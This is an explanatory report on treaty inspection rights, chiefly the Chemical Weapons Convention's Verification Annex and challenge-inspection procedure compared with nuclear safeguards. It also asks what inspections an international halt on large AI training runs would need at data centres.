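# Inspection rights agreed before a treaty takes effect or added afterwards: chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and an AI halt

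## What inspection rights are and how to compare their strength

An inspection right is a legal power to enter a site in another country and check whether that country is complying with a treaty. Governments that want to ban a weapon or another dangerous activity can write inspection rights into the treaty, so that a state accepts the ban and the inspectors together. Or they can agree on the ban first and negotiate later over where inspectors may go and what they may do. The chemical weapons treaty is the leading example of the first approach, and the nuclear weapons treaty is the leading example of the second. Governments negotiating an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems would face the same choice.

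The timing of an agreement on inspections matters because a government's reasons for accepting inspectors change at entry into force, the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it. Until then, a government that wants the ban has to accept the inspections too, but afterwards it already has the ban and can refuse additional inspections. Waiting also has advantages, because later negotiators know more about how states cheat, and a long argument over inspections before the ban takes effect leaves the dangerous activity unrestricted.

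The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to it as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Israel, India and Pakistan are among the states outside it, according to *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars* (Bottollier-Depois, 2026). Membership could fall, since members of Iran's parliament were debating in November 2026 whether to leave, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, which the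 nuclear field calls safeguards. The agency is older than the treaty, as its statute took effect on 29 July 1957, according to its glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022).

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 193 member states as of December 2025. Four states remain outside the convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. The convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

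### Declarations and inspections

Verification covers the declarations, measurements and inspections that treaty parties use to check one another's compliance. In both the nuclear and the chemical system, a state first declares its relevant sites and what it holds there. Inspectors then visit those sites regularly, in what are called routine inspections. Much of the work is bookkeeping. If a plant took in 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical, used 70 and shipped 25, then 5 tonnes should remain, and inspectors who find only 2 will ask about the missing 3. In *Verification of Disarmament Treaties* (2007), the international lawyer Michael Bothe describes such balances as the core of routine checking under both treaties.

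Governments can accept routine inspections partly because they know in advance where inspectors will go. Bothe points out that declaring sites also leaves the state some control over what is inspected. Routine inspections therefore miss any place the state left off its list.

To close that gap, treaties add inspections prompted by suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not. In the nuclear system, the IAEA rather than another government initiates a special inspection, an extra inspection it may seek under a safeguards agreement when routine information is not enough.

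An inspected state may have good reasons to refuse access to outsiders, and Bothe mentions the safety of industrial processes, trade secrets and military security. The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that lets a state shield secrets during an inspection while still answering the inspectors' question. Negotiators also protect their governments by drafting inspection rights narrowly. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, sum up the principle behind arms control inspection protocols as "everything not explicitly allowed is banned". Under such a protocol, an inspector can take a soil sample only if a clause allows it.

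### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration may misreport what it holds at a listed site, or it may leave a site out. Testing for misreporting, or correctness, is a finite task: inspectors visit the listed sites, count what is there and compare it with the declaration. Testing for omissions, or completeness, is much harder because inspectors have to look for things whose location, and perhaps existence, nobody has disclosed. Even if a reasonable search finds nothing, it cannot prove that the declaration is complete.

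Iraq is the standard example of the difference. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) describes how Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme alongside its declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors monitored only the declared facilities, so they could have accounted for all the declared material and still missed the programme. It came to light in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

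The completeness question also arose in South Africa, in friendlier circumstances. The country had built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily dismantled them, and outsiders needed some assurance that it had disclosed everything. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the IAEA received access "any time, anywhere" and used it to reconstruct the country's past nuclear activities. Because the government had an interest in being believed, the case is weak evidence of what the same access would reveal about a government with something to hide.

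Chemical weapons inspections have the same problem. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets from the Assad era had turned up in Syria once inspectors reached previously undeclared weapons sites (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*).

### Which documents bind which states

Inspection rights can be set out in a treaty, an annex, a model agreement or a decision by a treaty body, and the choice affects who must honour them.

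A treaty's articles bind every state that ratifies it, and its annexes do too if the treaty makes them part of the agreement. Article XVII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, makes the annexes "an integral part" of the convention. The Verification Annex, which sets out inspection rights and procedures in detail, therefore binds all 193 members just as the ban on chemical weapons does.

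A right in a model agreement, which is only a template, binds a state once that state concludes an agreement containing it. Nuclear safeguards work this way. Article III of the NPT obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards under it, but, as Gualtieri and colleagues note, the article does not lay down the procedures. Those come from a model, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's governing board approved in April 1971, a year after the treaty took effect. Bothe stresses that the legal basis in each country is its own bilateral agreement. A state that has joined the NPT but signed no safeguards agreement is in breach of its duty to sign one, but inspectors cannot enforce the model's terms against it. Under each agreement, a separate attachment for each facility fixes the control measures there. Gualtieri and colleagues add that the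 IAEA and the states do not usually publish these arrangements.

Decisions by treaty bodies are the hardest to generalise about because their effect depends on the powers that the treaty delegates. The IAEA's board creates no obligations for any state when it approves a model agreement, but on Bothe's account it can issue a binding order to a country to correct a problem the board has found there. The board's authority is still limited, because the IAEA is not the NPT's own organisation. Mayhew and colleagues observe that many questions about the NPT can be taken up only by its member states in the treaty's review process, whereas the OPCW can deal with the whole of its convention.

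The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its bodies change parts of the annexes for all parties, including those that disagree. If the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends a technical or administrative change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the conference of all members decides. But Article XV exempts the rules on challenge inspections from this procedure. Changing those rules requires a formal amendment, which needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. One government can therefore stop the others from weakening challenge inspections, but it can also block attempts to strengthen them, which is a real drawback of fixing rights early if the drafters got something wrong.

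### Seven measures of strength

"Strong" can mean several things when people apply it to inspection rights. Seven questions separate them:

1. Which places are open to inspectors?
2. How much notice does the state get?
3. Who can start an inspection?
4. Can the state, or anyone else, refuse it?
5. How many states does the right bind?
6. Do inspectors use it?
7. Does it survive a dispute?

A reader can answer the questions about places, notice, initiative and refusal from the legal text. Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 cover certain strategic points within declared facilities, while a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can go to any location under a state's jurisdiction or control. The Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, but this is counted to the team's planned arrival at the point of entry into the country, which may be far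 from the site. How much the extra travel time matters depends on how quickly a violator could move or clean up the evidence.

Who can start an inspection depends partly on who has the information. Governments have intelligence services, but they also have allies, trade deals and sources to protect. An agency's staff have fewer such interests, but they may need political backing before they can act. For example, the IAEA's board decides on a special inspection after consultations with the state concerned.

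A treaty body may be able to cancel an inspection, so it matters a lot whether the inspection goes ahead by default. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The inspection therefore proceeds if the council is deadlocked, which would not happen if the treaty required a three-quarters vote in favour. The inspected state may also refuse to let inspectors in. If the treaty gives it no lawful way to refuse, the refusal is a violation, but the inspectors still can't enter. Iraq's failure to cooperate hindered even the inspections that the UN Security Council imposed on it in 1991, which Bothe calls unlimited in law.

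An inspection right's reach should be measured by the number of states it covers, which can be smaller than the number that have joined the ban. The NPT has 191 parties, but Article III requires safeguards only for the non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states have concluded voluntary agreements with the IAEA. Which states are missing also matters. Bothe judged that the NPT, despite its huge membership, lacks the universality it needs because the countries outside it are important.

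A right's record of use is the easiest measure to misread. Inspection rights are partly meant to deter cheating, so a right that nobody invokes might be working perfectly or might be ineffective. To tell which, one has to find occasions when a party had serious grounds for suspicion and see what it did. Gualtieri and colleagues, who in 1995 wanted nuclear safeguards to borrow from the chemical convention, noted that its new methods were still unproven because the convention had not yet entered into force.

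Survival is whether inspection rights last when relations between the parties worsen. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had an elaborate system of on-site inspections and a joint commission for complaints. It collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the commission failed to settle the matter. A state can also withdraw from a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this on 90 days' notice if the state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and inspectors would then lose their rights under the convention in that state.

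The seven answers do not add up to a single score, and a right can be strong on some questions and weak on others. In an invented treaty, 120 states ban a type of rocket fuel. Any member may send inspectors anywhere in another member state on six hours' notice, and nobody may refuse. On paper this right is nearly perfect, but in twenty years no government uses it. One nearly does, but the request would expose its informant inside a neighbour's suspect plant, and the neighbour has hinted that it would respond by demanding to inspect a naval base. Over the same twenty years, the treaty's agency makes 900 routine visits to declared fuel plants, each with a week's warning, and finds two false inventories. Everything the members learn from inspections comes from these routine visits, even though the right to make them looks weak in the treaty text.

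### What an AI halt would have to check

An AI halt is an international agreement to stop training AI systems above a set scale or capability. The natural unit of scale is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform nearly 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days of uninterrupted work. Computing on that scale takes a great deal of specialised hardware, electricity and cooling, which companies and governments bring together in data centres. Data centres are therefore the obvious place to send inspectors, and a draft treaty for such a halt already has inspection terms. But having a building full of chips is not in itself a violation. The same machines can train a new model or answer questions from users of an old one, and inspectors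 cannot tell which by counting chips. The parties would need to check that a declared data centre is doing the work its owner declared, which is a test of correctness. They would also need to know whether any data centres are undeclared.

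## What the Chemical Weapons Convention fixed before it took effect

The inspection rights in the Chemical Weapons Convention came out of roughly two decades of talks at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned using chemical weapons in war, but it let states make and store them and had no inspectors. Negotiators wanted to get rid of the weapons and the factories that made them. That is hard to check from outside because ordinary chemical plants handle many of the same ingredients.

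### Negotiating the text

In April 1984 the American vice president, George H. W. Bush, presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva. It included short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which governments could not refuse, and the demand became known as "anywhere, any time". The Soviet Union at first rejected this, but in August 1987 it accepted mandatory challenge inspections. The United States then had to consider what its proposal would mean for its own weapons laboratories and intelligence sites. By July 1991 it had joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a softer procedure that gave the inspected state more time before entry and more room to negotiate what inspectors would see. A government risks little by demanding inspections that an adversary is sure to refuse, so the 1984 draft probably went further than Washington would have accepted at home.

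The talks ended in a rush. The UN General Assembly had urged the Conference on Disarmament to finish in 1992, and the conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) records 32 committee meetings between 24 January and 26 August that year. The committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, at first ran the negotiations on challenge inspections himself and left most other subjects to colleagues. On 18 May he circulated a working paper, WP.400, that combined the undisputed passages with proposed solutions to everything still in dispute. In June the British ambassador, Michael Weston, took over challenge inspections, with the ambassadors of Pakistan and France as the main advocates. Revised drafts followed on 22 June and 10 August.

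Von Wagner asked delegations to judge the August draft as a whole, because they had made concessions in one part in return for gains in another. Industrialised countries would receive most of the inspections of chemical plants. Developing countries wanted easier trade in chemicals, and the draft committed members to review their trade restrictions. States that owned chemical weapons had ten years to destroy them and could get a limited extension if they accepted additional inspections. This kind of trading is a good argument for settling inspections before a ban takes effect. Each government still wanted something from the others and accepted inspection rights as part of the deal.

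Several governments disliked the way the negotiations ended. Twelve developing countries, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan, had filed a joint paper on the challenge inspection article in June. Mexico supported the final draft but complained that real negotiation had stopped, beginning with the second version of WP.400, because the committee had to meet an arbitrary deadline. It also recalled that some delegations had found it hard to accept even the smallest change to the challenge inspection provisions. Another delegation declined to endorse the text, partly because of export controls it considered discriminatory, but did not block it.

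The delegations had some practical experience, because states had rehearsed inspections on their own territory. The Conference on Disarmament lists reports on a second Swiss trial inspection in October 1991, an Australian trial at a plant of the less dangerous kind in February 1992 and a Spanish trial of a challenge inspection that June. Austria tested whether it could identify which plants in its industry could make chemical weapons. Britain had rehearsed challenge inspections at some of its military sites and became one of the main backers of managed access. Officials could learn from these rehearsals which secrets an inspection really put at risk, but not how a hostile government would behave.

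Chemical companies would host most of the routine visits and had trade secrets to protect. Their representatives met governments at a conference in Canberra in September 1989 and backed a ban. In Geneva, a working group chaired by Ron Morris, an Australian, settled which plants a state had to declare, how the inspectorate would choose among them and what inspectors could do on arrival.

The negotiators also had nuclear safeguards as a working example for routine inspections. Like those safeguards, the convention uses a separate agreement for many individual sites, based on a common model. The delegations were still arguing over challenge inspections when Iraq's secret enrichment programme was discovered, which gave them a new argument for such inspections.

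### The Verification Annex, part by part

The Verification Annex has eleven parts and fills about 95 pages of the treaty as published by the OPCW, more than twice as many as the articles.

Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines terms, and Part II sets the rules common to all inspections. Many of these rules deal with small obstructions that could make a legal right useless. A government has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector, who otherwise counts as accepted. It may object later, but it can't remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of that inspection. It must issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, so that it can't delay a visit by holding up a visa application. Its points of entry must allow inspectors to reach every inspection site within 12 hours. Inspectors have diplomatic immunity and choose the items they examine. They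 can interview staff, but only with government representatives present.

Parts III, IV and V mainly cover the weapons and the factories that made them, and give inspectors almost total access. Inspectors may stay at a destruction plant throughout the active phase of its work and have unimpeded access to every part of it. They can enter at least 60 days before destruction starts to oversee and test the monitoring equipment. If a state converts a former weapons factory to peaceful production, inspectors may enter at any time for the next ten years. States can more easily grant such access at sites whose military purpose they have already admitted and renounced.

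Parts VI to IX cover peaceful chemistry, where governments and companies had more to lose. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics.

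A state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may run one small production facility, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each, plus a few other sites that make up to 10 kilograms a year. Inspectors check all of these sites systematically and can leave monitoring instruments behind. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything.

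For everything below Schedule 1, the rules loosen step by step:

| | Schedule 2 (Part VII) | Schedule 3 (Part VIII) | Other production facilities (Part IX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount above which a state declares a site | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
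| Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit without an agreed extension | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Choice of sites | By risk | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |
| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | If state and inspectors agree | If state and inspectors agree |

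No site in the table may receive more than two routine inspections a year. A state's Schedule 3 and other facilities also share an annual ceiling of 20 inspections, or three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites declared in those two groups, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. The ceiling reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a country with 2,000 would have at most 1 per cent of them inspected in any year. The cap spares large chemical industries a lot of disruption, but it also makes a routine inspection of any one of their plants very unlikely.

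Part IX has the lightest rules, but a plant it covers may be easier to convert to weapons production than one making a bulk Schedule 3 chemical if it is equipped to handle phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine safely. These elements are found in nerve agents and mustard gas. The treaty included the right to inspect Part IX plants, but the drafters postponed inspections until the fourth year after entry into force, and even then the members could decide otherwise.

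Part X contains the procedure for challenge inspections, and Part XI the rules for investigating an alleged use of chemical weapons. Under Part XI, inspectors can enter any area the alleged attack might have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps. They can take samples from victims and must send a first situation report within 24 hours of arriving in the country.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

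A challenge inspection can reach any place under the accused state's "jurisdiction or control". A US government commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, interprets this phrase to include ships and aircraft registered in the state, its military bases abroad and territory it occupies. According to the commentary, the negotiators could not agree whether a state controlled a chemical agent developed abroad by a company it partly owned, so they applied "control" to places, where international law was clearer. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the steps below are based on the treaty's text.

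The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. It must identify the provision it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its concern. It may withhold the site's exact location until just before the Director-General must notify the accused state, which limits what a leak from the council could reveal. The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request and checks that it is complete. Preparations for the inspection then begin, regardless of what the council is doing.

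The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes 31 votes, even though neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both states sit on the council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain. An accuser with a few reliable allies should be able to get nine abstentions.

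The accused state then learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The clock for almost everything else starts when they reach the point of entry. At an undeclared site, the latest permitted times are as follows:

| Hours after arrival at the point of entry | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has told the state which site the team will inspect. |
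| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate. |
| 12 | The state has started recording vehicles that leave the site. |
| 24 | Talks at the point of entry about the perimeter have ended. |
| 36 | The state has brought the team to a perimeter, and the team starts its own checks on exits. |
| 108 | The state has given access inside the perimeter that the accuser requested. |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, unless the state agreed to extend it. |

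Agreeing on the perimeter takes up much of this time. The accuser draws a line around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. If the accused state doesn't accept the line, it has 24 hours to propose another. Its alternative must enclose the whole area requested and should normally stay close to the original line, so the state can keep the inspectors further back but can't exclude a building. If the two sides still disagree, the state takes the team to the alternative perimeter, where they continue to negotiate for up to 72 hours. After that the state's line becomes final, but the state must still give access inside the area originally requested. The 72 hours and the 36 allowed for reaching the perimeter make up the 108-hour limit.

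While negotiations continue, the inspectors can work outside the perimeter, in a band 50 metres wide. They may take air, soil and effluent samples there and use monitoring instruments. They also photograph and log the traffic coming out and may inspect departing vehicles, although the state can limit what they see inside them. People leaving on foot and private passenger cars are exempt from inspection.

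With the minimum notice, the accused state can have five days between learning the location and opening the site. For the first 24 hours it need not record what leaves. For the next 24 it may keep the record itself, because the inspectors might not have reached the site. A government could use the five days to remove documents or a small stock of munitions by truck. Stripping out a production line and cleaning the building and soil well enough to fool a chemical analysis would be much harder. The procedure is therefore better suited to finding a factory than a small stockpile.

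Inspectors wait at most 27 hours after arriving in the country to enter a declared facility, compared with up to 108 hours for a site the state never declared. The state must bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours. At a declared weapons site or a plant declared under the industry rules, it must then give them access after a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan, which together last at most three hours. The drafters allowed the longest delay at the sites where challenge inspections matter most, presumably because those would include the military and intelligence installations that governments most wanted to protect.

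Once inside, the team has 84 hours to inspect unless the accused state agrees to more. It sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and may ask the OPCW to keep unrelated confidential information out of circulation. The final version is due by day 30 and goes to all members. It must describe what the inspectors found and how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the council can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

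### Managed access as a legal device

In the first plan for challenge inspections, a state either let the inspectors in or broke the treaty. Managed access adds possibilities in between. Part X gives the inspected state a right to protect national security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and lists examples of how it may do so:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
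- log off computer systems and turn off data indicators;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings and keep the rest closed;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

A state that uses these protections to hide an object or close a room must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway. It must also allow "the greatest degree of access" compatible with any constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may not use any of these protections to conceal a violation.

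Some of the measures that protect a site's secrets barely limit the inspectors. A laboratory test that reports only whether a nerve agent is present gives them what they need without revealing the recipe for a company's new pesticide. Letting them enter only some of the buildings limits them more. If one of 20 similar buildings holds illegal weapons and the inspectors may pick five, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If two buildings hold weapons, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 45 per cent. Whether that is enough to deter a violation depends on how much the government fears exposure. Another protective measure, shutting down the computers, would matter little at a nerve-gas plant, but at a data centre suspected of training a banned AI system it could hide what the inspectors had come to see.

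The weak point is that nobody on the spot can settle a dispute over what counts as reasonable. The inspectors and the state negotiate how much access to allow at each place, and if they fail to agree, the inspectors can only report what they were not allowed to see. Even so, if a government refuses for 84 hours to open one particular shed, that gives the other members some evidence, though not proof. The IAEA's members later borrowed managed access for nuclear inspections when they wrote the Additional Protocol.

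### Changing the annex under Article XV

The negotiators expected chemistry and industry to change and did not want to renegotiate the treaty every time, so Article XV includes a simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes. Any member can propose one, and the Director-General has 60 days to assess it before the Executive Council makes its recommendation. If an objection sends the matter to the conference of all members, the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when it can't reach consensus. An approved change normally binds all members 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

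This procedure covers technical and administrative changes to most of the Verification Annex, including the thresholds and notice periods for industry. It is also the only way members can change the lists of chemicals. It cannot be used to change Part X, which governs challenge inspections, or the definitions that apply only to those inspections. Also exempt are the sections of the Confidentiality Annex on how the OPCW handles secret information and how states may protect it during inspections. The drafters exempted both the challenge inspection right and the secrecy rules, which makes sense if states accepted each in exchange for the other.

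The title page of the OPCW's edition of the convention lists three sets of changes since 1993, one of which corrected a small mistake. The convention originally required 30 days' notice before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical between members. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on that list, also has medical and diagnostic uses in tiny amounts. In 1999 the members dropped the waiting period for medical transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin. A second change, in 2005, concerned converting former weapons factories.

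The third change updated Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, in response to recent attacks. In November 2019 the members approved two proposals, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia, according to a report carried by China Daily. Both took effect in June 2020. The procedure worked even though Russia was on bad terms with the other three governments, and the new list bound every member without ratification.

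Part X can be changed only by formal amendment, and at least a third of the members must first support holding a conference on the proposal. Even if nobody there votes against it, ratification could take years. If 150 members voted in favour, all 150 would have to ratify the amendment, and one slow legislature could delay it for the rest. None of the changes listed by the OPCW touches Part X, so the 108 hours and the list of protective measures that governments agreed in 1992 still bind their successors.

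### What the drafters left to the Preparatory Commission

The convention opened for signature with many details missing. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) includes, from page 192, material for a Preparatory Commission that would prepare for the convention to take effect. The commission, open to every state that signed, began work in The Hague in early 1993. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came on 31 October 1996, so the commission had just over four years.

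The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW set up a provisional secretariat and a laboratory, agreed procedures for testing samples, and had 148 trainee inspectors on a course by January 1997. When the ban took effect that April, an inspectorate was almost ready to enforce it. But the commission's *Final Report* (1997) lists unresolved issues under 63 numbered items. Some are obscure, such as the treatment of castor bean processing plants, whose raw material contains the poison ricin. Others affected inspections directly, including detailed guidelines for challenge inspections, the timing of their notification and several of the model agreements for individual facilities.

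It had also failed to agree on a list of approved inspection equipment. Under the Verification Annex, a state may not stop inspectors from bringing approved equipment, but the conference of members must approve the list. Without one, inspectors had a right to bring equipment, but states could still dispute which equipment that right covered.

All of this happened before the treaty took effect, which complicates the case for agreeing on everything early. The commission took every decision by consensus, and its members could no longer trade one part of the treaty against another as they had in Geneva. They had already signed the text, and it would take effect even if guidelines were unresolved, so a government that disliked a proposed rule could wait. When negotiators settle a detail may matter less than whether they still need to settle it to get something else they want.

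The dispute over old chemical weapons shows the effect such a gap could have. European countries still dig up shells from the world wars, and treating every rusted shell as part of a modern arsenal would be absurd. The convention therefore puts weapons made before 1925 in a separate class, which states may dispose of as toxic waste. Weapons made between 1925 and 1946 count as old only if they have deteriorated too far to be used. Those that pass this test get a more flexible inspection regime, while the rest must go through the full procedure for declaring and destroying a chemical arsenal. But the drafters left the criteria for "usable" to guidelines that the members would approve later, and the commission could not produce any.

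Almost three years after the convention took effect, its members still disagreed about how far a bulk chemical had to break down before it became unusable, and how small a quantity had to be before it no longer posed a risk, according to the OPCW's *Proposed Verification Measures for Old Chemical Weapons Produced Between 1925 and 1946* (2000). Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom had declared 20 sites with weapons from those years. Inspectors had made 16 visits, but the disagreement kept the OPCW from closing the report on any of them. It also kept open another 11 inspection files, on weapons abandoned in China. Only Italy and the United Kingdom had sent in their general plans for destruction, so the OPCW did not know what progress Germany and Japan had made.

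The inspectors could enter the sites and examine the shells throughout, because the treaty gave them that right, but they lacked an agreed standard for interpreting their findings. In February 2000 the OPCW's secretariat announced that it would apply the draft guidelines provisionally until the Executive Council decided the matter, and in December it followed up with *Detailed Verification Measures for the Application of Usability Criteria for Chemical Weapons* (2000).

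## How the chemical inspection rights have worked since 1997

### Routine inspections

Disputes like the one over old shells delayed some cases, but the OPCW's inspectors were busy from the start. They carried out 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

In the early years most of the inspection effort went to weapons sites. Mathews, an Australian who helped to draft the industry rules, put their share at about 85 per cent of inspection resources up to 2003. One reason was that the Preparatory Commission decided inspectors had to be at destruction plants continuously. The annex calls for continuous monitoring of these plants with instruments and the physical presence of inspectors, which Mathews had understood to mean that only the instruments must run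 without a break. The commission left many other details unresolved, but it made this right stronger than Mathews remembered intending, and the continuous presence took a lot of staff time.

Inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). Eight states had declared chemical weapons. The original members were supposed to finish destroying theirs by 2007, but Russia held 40,000 tonnes and could not afford the estimated $6 billion cost of destroying them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001). Some older weapons remain. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items that its forces abandoned in China, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive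 Council* (2026).

In 2025 the OPCW also carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. The mix has changed a lot since the early 2000s, when Mathews recorded the annual plans:

| Type of site | Planned for 2002 | Planned for 2003 | Carried out in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 40 | 38 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Other production facilities | 32 | 60 | 130 |
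| Total | 132 | 132 | 200 |

The growth is in the other production facilities, the Part IX plants. Mathews notes that many experts thought these plants the most relevant to recent weapons programmes, and that Iraq had used some of them in the 1980s. Pakistan objected in 2003 that inspecting relatively harmless plants should not reduce inspections of plants that handle listed chemicals.

Mathews found that most inspections went smoothly. Money has been a bigger problem than access. The annex gives inspectors a right to visit a plant, but members have to pay for the visits every year. In February 2001 the Director-General, José Bustani, warned that a budget shortfall might cut industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but it told members in March 2026 that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing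 the 2026 plan.

Routine inspections also exclude the tear gases that states hold for policing, although states must declare them. The convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, but OPCW laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine collected along the front line. The Director-General told members in November 2025 that his staff could not verify that states used such chemicals only for policing.

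### Keeping ready for a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed this and added that nobody had requested an investigation of alleged use under Part XI either. Governments that made accusations in 2026 used milder procedures.

The Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, still trains for both. In the year before that update, 11 new inspectors qualified for such missions, 13 inspectors practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia, and ten people set up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. The OPCW keeps equipment ready at its technology centre and can follow deployed teams around the clock from a control room. Keeping experienced inspectors is harder because they may normally serve for only seven years. In November 2024 the members allowed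 the Director-General to rehire former inspectors.

Many members have done less to prepare, even where the annex obliges them to. By the end of May 2025, 144 of the 193 had issued or promised two-year visas, or required none. But 51 had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies an inspection team could use. The missing entry points could matter most, because an accused state could delay an inspection by arguing about where the team may land.

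Transport is another weakness. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. Trial inspections had used teams of about ten, but the scenario assumed 30 inspectors, and the two airlines that flew to the country had only ten free seats per flight. In its 2025 update, the OPCW was still asking members for aircraft and flight clearances arranged in advance.

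### Why nobody has requested one

Governments accuse each other of violating the convention quite freely, which casts doubt on the common explanation that they don't request inspections because accusing another state is politically damaging. Tucker recounts that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its first years, and that Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the executive council of the OPCW* referred to "Russia’s habitual use of prohibited chemicals", but the UK did not ask for an inspection, and neither had the United States or Cuba.

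Requesting a challenge inspection is riskier than making an accusation in a speech, because the inspection tests the accusation. The supporting information may expose an informant or an intercepted call. Tucker suspected that this was why the United States never followed up its claim in 2000 that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons. The inspectors might also find nothing. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to see a pattern of oddities that suggested a violation. A government that had cheated could claim that such a report cleared it. These are informed guesses, since there has been no real challenge inspection, but they are consistent with a procedure that can give the accused state five days to remove evidence.

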